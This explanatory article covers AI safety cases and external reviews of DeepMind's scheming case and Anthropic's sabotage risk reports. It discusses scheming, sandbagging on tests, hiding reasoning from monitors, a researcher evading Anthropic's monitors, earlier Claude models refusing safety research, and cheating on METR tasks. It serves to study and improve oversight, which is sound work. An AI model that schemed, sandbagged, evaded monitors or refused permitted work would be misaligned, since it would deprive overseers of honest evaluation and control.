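# Safety case review of large AI training runs and deployments

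## What a safety case is and what an approval body decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer or operator writes it, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority then decides whether the system may go ahead. The practice entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and industries from railways to military aviation have since adopted it. Since 2024, researchers, several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have been adapting it to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

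The applicant is the developer or operator seeking permission for a training run or deployment. It knows the system better than any reviewer, selects the evidence, and benefits from approval. An approval body is any public or private body whose agreement the applicant needs, in law or in practice, before going ahead. It can be a national regulator, or a company's own board if the board can actually refuse.

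### The parts of a safety case

Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all of this holds. The applicant has to explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, so a folder of test results or a checklist of good practices does not qualify as a safety case.

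Engineers usually lay the argout out as a tree, with the top claim at the root, sub-claims that together imply it below, and evidence at the ends of the branches. For example, the developer of a hypothetical model, M, wants to offer it through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. The developer uses an inability argument, which is that M is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. The tree for biological weapons alone might look like this:

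- Top claim: over the next twelve months, API access to M carries less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a biological attack with 1,000 or more deaths.
  - Claim 1: a model adds materially to that chance only if it can do at least one of five listed tasks.
    - Claim 1.1: the list covers every route on which a model's help would matter. Evidence: a threat analysis and interviews with outside virologists.
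    - Claim 1.2: novices using a model that fails all five tasks get no further than novices with a search engine. Evidence: a controlled trial.
  - Claim 2: M cannot do any of the five tasks today.
    - Claim 2.1: M fails all five in tests. Evidence: an evaluation report, with scripts that a reviewer can rerun.
    - Claim 2.2: the tests drew out the best that M can do. Evidence: results from outside testers who tried to train and prompt M past its limits.
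  - Claim 3: M will not become able to do them within the twelve months.
    - Claim 3.1: better prompts and tools will add less than the margin by which M failed. Evidence: a forecast from earlier models.
    - Claim 3.2: nobody will steal M and train it further. Evidence: a security audit.

The numerical limit comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who offer it as an illustration and don't claim that a case like this would be sound. Their sketch also shows how to write down an assumption. It allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tools, plus extra training worth 10% of the original computation. Once that allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new case.

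A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. If a customer gets M to complete one of the five tasks, claim 2 is false, even though M failed all five in the tests. If M can recognise a test and underperform in it, its scores no longer support claim 2. Buhl and colleagues raise this possibility.

The reasoning that connects one level of the argument to the next matters as much as the evidence, and applicants can easily skip it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies a published AI template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. If each of the six lowest claims in the tree has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is about 53%. The other 47% is the chance that at least one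 is false, which is very different from the chance of an attack. Still, a forecast, a trial and some interviews can't produce a figure like one in ten million, and a reviewer should ask where the applicant got it.

Inability arguments were the natural starting point in 2024 because developers already tested for dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models crossed the thresholds. The applicant must then argue that safeguards would contain the model (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). None of these three arguments had well-established methods in 2024.

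### Training, internal deployment and release

A developer may need permission at three points, with different evidence to hand at each.

Before a training run starts, the model does not exist, so the safety case has to rest on forecasts, earlier models, and the developer's security and plans for stopping. Once training is under way, evaluators can test intermediate versions, so the review can include hold points, which are stages the developer may not pass until the reviewer agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models along the lines of aircraft certification. The regulator first authorises training based on a timeline, capability forecasts, and verified security measures. During the run, the regulator lists requirements for deployment and the applicant plans an experiment for each. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends checkpoints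 at which developers must present an affirmative safety case before moving on. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed part of the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release, and it exposes fewer people than public release does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected harm from cyber misuse under different kinds of access. On its estimates for June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models fell clearly within the acceptable range, while public API access did not. The paper calls for better-calibrated figures. Its comparison does not cover the danger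 that a model used inside a laboratory can help build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A regulator would have trouble enforcing such a rule because internal use is hard to see from outside, and *Certified Safe* lists internal use among the main enforcement problems.

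Release brings the widest exposure, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot be undone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, separates the danger of training from the danger of use in a formula. The monthly rate of catastrophe is [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S), where F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. The h term is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it accrues month by month. The k term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. An approval body that halts training removes the k term but not the h term. Gan's baseline assumes that the two have equal weight over the whole period, but nobody has measured the split.

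### Approving, being notified, auditing, stopping

Proposals for AI oversight mix four powers, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing.

Where approval is required in advance, a firm may not sell a product, or in some schemes even develop it, without explicit approval. A duty to notify requires the developer to file its documents but lets it carry on without waiting for a decision. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim step in which regulators would receive safety cases and learn from them, but have no formal power to penalise or restrict a deployment. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Jonathan Tam (2026) explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

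An auditor checks a developer's practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading companies, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. But even a damning audit cannot take a model off the market without a separate power to do so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

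An authority with the power to order a stop has to act first, and it acts after the fact or at the last minute. Several bills in Congress would create such a power, but none had become law by late November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons committee report, also treats the powers as distinct, with separate headings for independent verification, pre-release evidence, incident reporting and the power to stop. One authority can hold several of these powers. In August 2026, for example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that the US government receive confidential filings, examine developers and issue emergency orders subject to prompt court review.

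### Who must prove what

These powers also determine who bears the burden of proof. A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the applicant has to show otherwise. A stop order usually reverses this. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the evidence about M is thin in both directions, M stays in the laboratory under advance approval but remains on sale under the draft bill.

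The standard of acceptance is the test that the case must pass. It can be a number, like the one in ten million above, or a comparison. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, often aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Other industries commonly use three bands. Risks above an upper limit are forbidden, risks below a lower limit are accepted, and the operator must reduce risks in between until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

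*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major regulatory framework for AI defines acceptable risk quantitatively. It proposes that an authority set a tolerable failure probability and that developers use statistical testing to verify that their systems meet it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) favour numerical thresholds as one input but oppose using them as the sole basis for a decision, because estimates of AI risk are poor and a hard limit rewards whoever produces a low estimate.

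That temptation is a reason to care about independence, a reviewer's freedom from the applicant in money, in organisation and in access to information. A reviewer can have one of these freedoms without the others. An audit firm that the applicant hires may have its own staff and see everything, but it wants to be hired again next year. A university group with its own grant doesn't depend on the applicant for money, but if it works from published documents it sees only what the applicant chose to publish. A company's internal safety team sees the most but has the least freedom from the company. Buhl and colleagues describe this trade-off inside companies, where an ethics board has more distance than the safety team but less time and hands-on knowledge.

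Most remedies address one sense at a time. ARI would let developers choose among accredited verifiers at first and have the government assign them in the final phase, which would weaken the commercial tie between verifiers and developers. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access addresses what information they can see.

### The simplest decision rule

However rich the evidence, the approval body has to turn it into a yes or a no. Let B be the benefit if all goes well, L the loss if harm occurs, and p the probability of harm. Refusal counts as zero. Approval then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if

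p < B/(B + L).

The limit is 0.1% when L = 999B and 1% when L = 99B. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has established the ratio of L to B for any AI model.

Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that point as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The highest tolerable chance that a treated patient is healthy is therefore B/(B + H).

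The rule is simple because it leaves out a good deal, including the harm from delay. If refusal itself does harm D, for example because patients wait longer for a drug that the model would help to find, the limit rises to (B + D)/(B + L). If D equals B, the limit doubles from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. Delay can also reduce risk. In Gan's calibration, which is a scenario and not an estimate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A temporary refusal may therefore be worth more than zero.

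Losses to third parties matter more for the question of who should decide. Suppose the developer keeps all of B but would bear only a hundredth of L. If it applied the same formula to its own gains and losses, it would accept a 9% chance of harm, while society's limit is 0.1%. Similarly, in Gan's model each competing laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. This gap arises even when the developer acts in good faith, which is the strongest reason for putting the decision outside the company.

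The calculation also leaves out repeated approvals. A body that grants 100 approvals, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, has accepted a cumulative chance of harm of about 9.5%. Reviewers also cannot measure p directly. To show with 95% confidence that harm follows fewer than one deployment in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 comparable deployments without harm. There are not that many frontier models, so the estimate of p will always rest on argument.

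If L is extinction and someone treats that as an infinite loss, the limit falls to zero and the rule forbids everything. Feakins and colleagues notice this problem and turn to ALARP, under which an operator may stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. That helps less than they suggest, because no finite cost is disproportionate to averting an infinite loss, so somebody still has to put a finite value on L.

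### What the AI versions leave out

Clymer and co-authors proposed safety cases for AI in 2024, and later that year Buhl and colleagues worked out how companies and regulators could use them. Companies already had safety frameworks, which are organisation-wide policies on testing and safeguards. A safety case concerns one system, and it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds is safe enough. For regulators, Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with fixed rules. Rules are easier to check and to enforce consistently, while safety cases suit a field that changes quickly and has few developers, who hold most of the expertise. They acknowledged that review is subjective, that regulators can come to depend on industry, and that the format invites confirmation bias without a capable reviewer. They also found little empirical evidence that safety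 cases work in any industry.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from the safety engineering tradition, object that AI safety cases omit much of the established method. In established practice, work on the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engineer argues from choices made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Safety engineers also start by identifying hazards, while AI authors tend to start from a short list of catastrophes. This leaves it unclear whether, for example, a wrongly specified goal counts as a hazard before it could cause billions of dollars in damage. The AI literature also rarely names a risk owner, the person who must accept the residual risk (what remains after all safeguards) or pay to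 reduce it further.

Some of this criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to sketch the case while planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. Still, the critics fairly observe that most of the literature focuses on deployment and that none of the AI safety case papers they surveyed had passed formal peer review. Their own alternative is a sketch that uses published research as evidence, not results from an actual system. It starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, divides this into two hazardous events (deceptive alignment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), and bases its argument on controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

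The two papers disagree about whether a regulator should also receive a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that it might. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, but add that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases. Those rejections are therefore weak evidence against using a risk case alongside a safety case.

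The person who signs a safety case may not understand it, even if the case is complete. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to be proof that the people who wrote it understood the system, but time pressure and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence of that. They propose that each decision-maker show they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

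Four questions therefore apply to any approval regime, for AI or anything else:

1. Who decides?
2. What standard must the applicant meet, and with what evidence?
3. How independent is the reviewer of the applicant, in money, organisation and access to information?
4. What happened when the reviewer refused an application, failed to catch a danger or punished a breach?

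## Outside reviewers examine safety cases by Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Outside reviewers have published detailed examinations of safety arguments from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The developers decided whether to use or release their models, and the reviewers could only say publicly whether the arguments held up. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case relied on published documents, whereas METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, read Anthropic's confidential drafts and questioned its staff.

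### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which is the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way while in use inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. By their account, it runs roughly like this:

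- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned (had aims its developer did not intend).
  - Claim 1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
    - Claim 1.1: it needs that much stealth because humans under the company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and models face oversight that works at least as well. Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".
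    - Claim 1.2: it needs situational awareness. Evidence: expert consensus.
  - Claim 2: the model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
    - Claim 2.1: the stealth tests reflect what real scheming would take, and the model does worse on them than humans do.
    - Claim 2.2: a model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness, and this model fails them.

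Stealth is a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

If claim 1 is right, DeepMind needs to establish only one half of claim 2, because a model that lacks either stealth or situational awareness can't cause severe harm by scheming. Even if the stealth tests turned out to be worthless, the conclusion would still follow from the awareness tests. But this depends entirely on claim 1. Suppose a model with stealth but no situational awareness could do severe harm because a user had put everything it needed to know into its instructions. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both abilities, and the reviewers recommend that it rewrite the argument that way.

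DeepMind's researchers had acknowledged many of the weaknesses, including 10 of the 20 defeaters that the review lists. They warned that a model might evade oversight by working very fast or by writing code too advanced for its overseers to follow, and that a company might supervise models less closely than people because supervision costs money. They also warned that their tests might be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage in real work, that better tools could raise the scores later, and that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. They had few human results for comparison, and they called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the residual risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

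DeepMind limited the argument to immediate successors within four months. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, so neither the safety case nor the review is evidence about what a current Gemini model can do. The reviewers also object that DeepMind did not tie the four-month limit to anything measurable, even though developers are working hard to improve planning and other skills that make a model both more useful and better at scheming.

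### How the reviewers went about it

The team had six members, who each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, and some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the team started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team relied only on what DeepMind had published.

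The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion, so in practice reviewers try to refute the case. Each member of the team first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then tried to determine the case's purpose, what system and setting it covered, and when it would expire. It made its own model of the system and its own list of ways harm could occur. Two members searched every claim for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also checked the general theories behind the argument, weighed the test results, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not established its conclusion.

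Bloomfield helped write both the method and the review, so the exercise is weak evidence that Assurance 2.0 works better than a careful reading. The six reviewers report that their first, unstructured reading raised many of their doubts, at least once they had pooled their notes, and that they could already see the case was incomplete. They had studied the method the week before, so this was not a naive reading. They never fully examined some of those early doubts, including the concern that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

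The reviewers spent much of their effort supplying what DeepMind had left out. The safety case did not define "severe harm", and a separate DeepMind paper left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale of harms. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The answer greatly affects how many people a failure could reach.

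The reviewers also could not establish whether anyone had used the safety case to make a decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Even after four person-months of review, the public record does not show who decided or by what standard.

The reviewers' model of the system has eleven components, including memory, software tools, monitors and the people who assign and approve work. DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. This is a serious gap, because the other components can supply what the language model lacks. A model needs much less situational awareness to do damage if an engineer gives it a privileged account and a description of the company's network.

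They also worked out four routes to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens the safety tools that the company will later use on its successor.
- Staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems.
- A misaligned model causes harm directly.
- An employee gives a model far too much access by mistake.

Overreliance and employee error don't require scheming, so a model could pass all of DeepMind's tests and still be involved in a disaster. This objection is partly about wording, because DeepMind's top claim covers any severe harm while its text is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers suggest narrowing the claim as one remedy. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, but DeepMind would then need another safety case for the harms it excluded.

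### Whether ordinary oversight is enough

Claim 1.1 relies on the idea that a company's normal supervision stops its employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They had a similar objection to the "expert consensus" on situational awareness, because one of the two papers DeepMind cited for it also describes ways alignment can fail without any situational awareness.

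The reviewers respond to claim 1.1 by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system caused a disaster without any skill at hiding, because the ordinary checks failed.

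CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. I think the premise still fails, but a defender of DeepMind could also reasonably reply that both incidents were accidents, and that a saboteur would have to find a suitable flaw and get it past colleagues who might be suspicious.

A review process that can miss a harmful change made by accident can also miss the same change made on purpose. An appendix to the review also mentions the rogue-trading case at Société Générale, a closer parallel because the trader concealed what he did.

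### Weighing the test results

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A reviewer needs to know how much a failed test should raise confidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose that before any testing, a reviewer puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a model lacks some dangerous capability, which is 80% confidence. The model then fails the tests. A model without the capability would fail them with probability 0.95, and a model with it would fail them with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the failure multiplies the odds by

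0.95 / 0.4 = 2.375,

so they rise to 9.5 to 1, or about 90% confidence. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the tests are much sharper. The multiplier becomes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, the odds rise to 76 to 1, and confidence reaches about 99%.

These inputs are invented. The most important one, the probability that a capable model would fail the tests, is also the hardest to find out. It could be close to 1 if capable models sandbag, meaning that they underperform on purpose. The multiplier would then be about 0.95, and the reviewer would end up 79% confident, slightly less than before the tests.

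Counting related tests as independent can also overstate the evidence. If the eleven awareness tests were independent and each had a multiplier of 2.375, failing all of them would raise the odds from 4:1 to more than 54,000:1. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven were variations on a single pattern, which leaves about three distinct tests and odds of about 54:1.

Barrett and colleagues structured their own weighing of the evidence this way but declined to publish numbers, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They also thought the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to actual use, which more precise arithmetic can't settle. The two members who did the weighing found the process a useful discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

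Instead, the team gave verbal grades. It judged the stealth results to be moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The awareness results got the same two grades for the corresponding claims. In both cases, the model might have failed for some other reason, such as poor planning, and it might do better with the tools and memory of a real deployment. The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's case. Two others were weak evidence against it, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

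### The three counter-cases

In one counter-case, reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests cannot support its conclusion. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and its tests record what a model does in a few situations, while its claim is about what the model can do. The reviewers add that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method of black-box testing can show this.

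Another objection concerns the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who reviews the model's work, how fast reviewers can step in, or who can shut the model down. Models can produce more output than people can read, and tired or trusting reviewers miss problems. If models also help write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight the safety case depends on.

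The last counter-case concerns the organizational controls around the model. Even perfect test results for one version provide little evidence about the next update. Someone has to control changes, protect the testing software from tampering, and have the authority to overrule commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence of such controls alongside product tests, but DeepMind's safety case offered none.

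The reviewers claim that DeepMind had not shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be safe by the standard they would apply to a high-stakes deployment, though they do not claim that the model was dangerous. This is a demanding standard for a document that may have been a research exercise. Taken literally, a one-in-a-billion requirement would rule out every frontier model whose safety case rests on behavioural tests, however good its results. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field. But their objections to the undefined terms and the unsupported premise about oversight would still apply under a much milder standard.

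The review came out almost a year after the safety case and does not report that DeepMind changed any decision. The reviewers say that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks reconstructing them.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic gave its reviewer much more to work with. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already on the market, would take misaligned actions on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which now calls for risk reports. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025 with an internal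 review and one by METR.

The report went through nine routes to catastrophe, from sabotaged safety research to poisoned training data. It relied on three general claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of exchanges with Anthropic, starting on 20 August. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and talked to Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of ten assumptions, including that the model had never appeared to underperform deliberately in training. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview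 employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led to the review's most important discovery. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading it. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, making the text a poor indication of what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

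METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might engage in simple misaligned reasoning, and might recognise tests, without writing any of this down. METR thought this unlikely and not enough to overturn the conclusion, largely because the model's abilities were limited. The final version of its review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, mostly because Anthropic had changed the report. METR had to take some things on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next, which it could not directly verify.

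### The 2026 reviews

METR began a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, after the model's release, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR was noticeably less comfortable with the reasoning. It rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR knew of several small misbehaviours that those tests had missed, including cheating on METR's own tasks, and suspected there were more.

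The other large disagreement was about capability. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said none of them thought the model could do so within three months. But five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, so it recommended proper tests instead.

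In its private answers, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors. METR also learned that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check of the unscanned tasks was reassuring. After Anthropic revised its report in early March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

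The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, supplied evidence, but neither the DeepMind nor the Anthropic reviews needed its approval. Its staff had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had improved on this. AISI has been interested in safety cases since at least August 2024, when Geoffrey Irving published *Safety cases at AISI*.

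METR then reviewed Anthropic's argument that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a summary published on 8 May, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The argument rested on the same staff survey, and METR now had the questions. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so those who thought the chance was 40% and those who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. Respondents also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

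METR also found that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR's earlier review had made the same mistake, saying that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, before METR received more detail. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops the objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count.

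METR nonetheless accepted the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The earlier review of Opus 4.6 also gave weight to several weeks of uneventful public use. Public use is reasonable evidence, but a body that approves models before release doesn't have it. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

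Timing also limited METR's review, which does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model on 7 April, a month before METR published its review.

### Who controlled what the public could read

Anthropic decided what to redact from its own reports, and METR commented on those decisions. In 2025, METR judged the redactions justified on balance, and persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of what it had removed. In March 2026, Anthropic made five redactions. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside, but said that none of the hidden material had much influence on METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, although METR's account is more credible than a developer's assurance about its own redactions.

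Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. It changed nothing in 2025. In 2026 it had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to replace with a right to redact only sensitive details. METR reworded one minor point in the March review and made no redactions in the May one. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Even so, a reviewer that needs the applicant's consent to publish is not fully independent, however much it gets to see. Payment is a separate problem, which also arises in California's plan for licensed private reviewers.

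| Review | What the reviewers saw | What this let them find | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Published documents, with brief contact before and after | Undefined terms, overlapping tests and an unsupported premise about oversight | Could comment on a draft |
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, a checklist and one interview | Possible training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Reviewed the text and changed nothing |
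| METR, March 2026 | An unredacted draft and more than two dozen answers | A flawed sabotage experiment and gaps in a scan of training tasks | Could veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| METR, May 2026 | Survey questions, a confidential supplement and summaries of follow-ups | Leading wording and a miscounted answer | Could veto; no redactions |

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found logical faults that anyone with the paper and enough time could have found. METR used private access to find factual faults, and no reader of the published reports could have discovered the training pressure or the miscounted answer. But METR's review was not a complete substitute for the other team's approach, because METR mostly worked through the claims and routes to harm that Anthropic had chosen, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case drew up their own list before judging the developer's argument.

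METR has since tried working with closer access to developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with METR writing the argument itself rather than reviewing a developer's. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic and got past the company's existing monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

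METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct its reports, and Anthropic suggested steps to reduce the training pressure on future models' reasoning. METR reports no case of Anthropic delaying or withdrawing a release because of a review, and all the models were already public when the reviews began.

An outside review can also miss problems in sections it doesn't cover. METR's May review left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers in that area, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is about the company's next report. The company also raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

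## OpenAI's review of its own training runs and releases

METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could criticise an argument but could not block a model. At OpenAI, the people who can block a training run or release have done so several times since July 2026. All of them work for the company or sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. OpenAI has also begun to apply safety cases to training itself, a stage that gets little attention in most writing on AI safety cases.

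### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

OpenAI set up its review system in December 2023, shortly after its board had briefly ousted chief executive Sam Altman. An internal advisory group would examine safety reports and send recommendations to the executives and the board. The executives would decide whether to release a model, but the board could reverse their decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*.

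OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, keeps this division of labour. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees both. This is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

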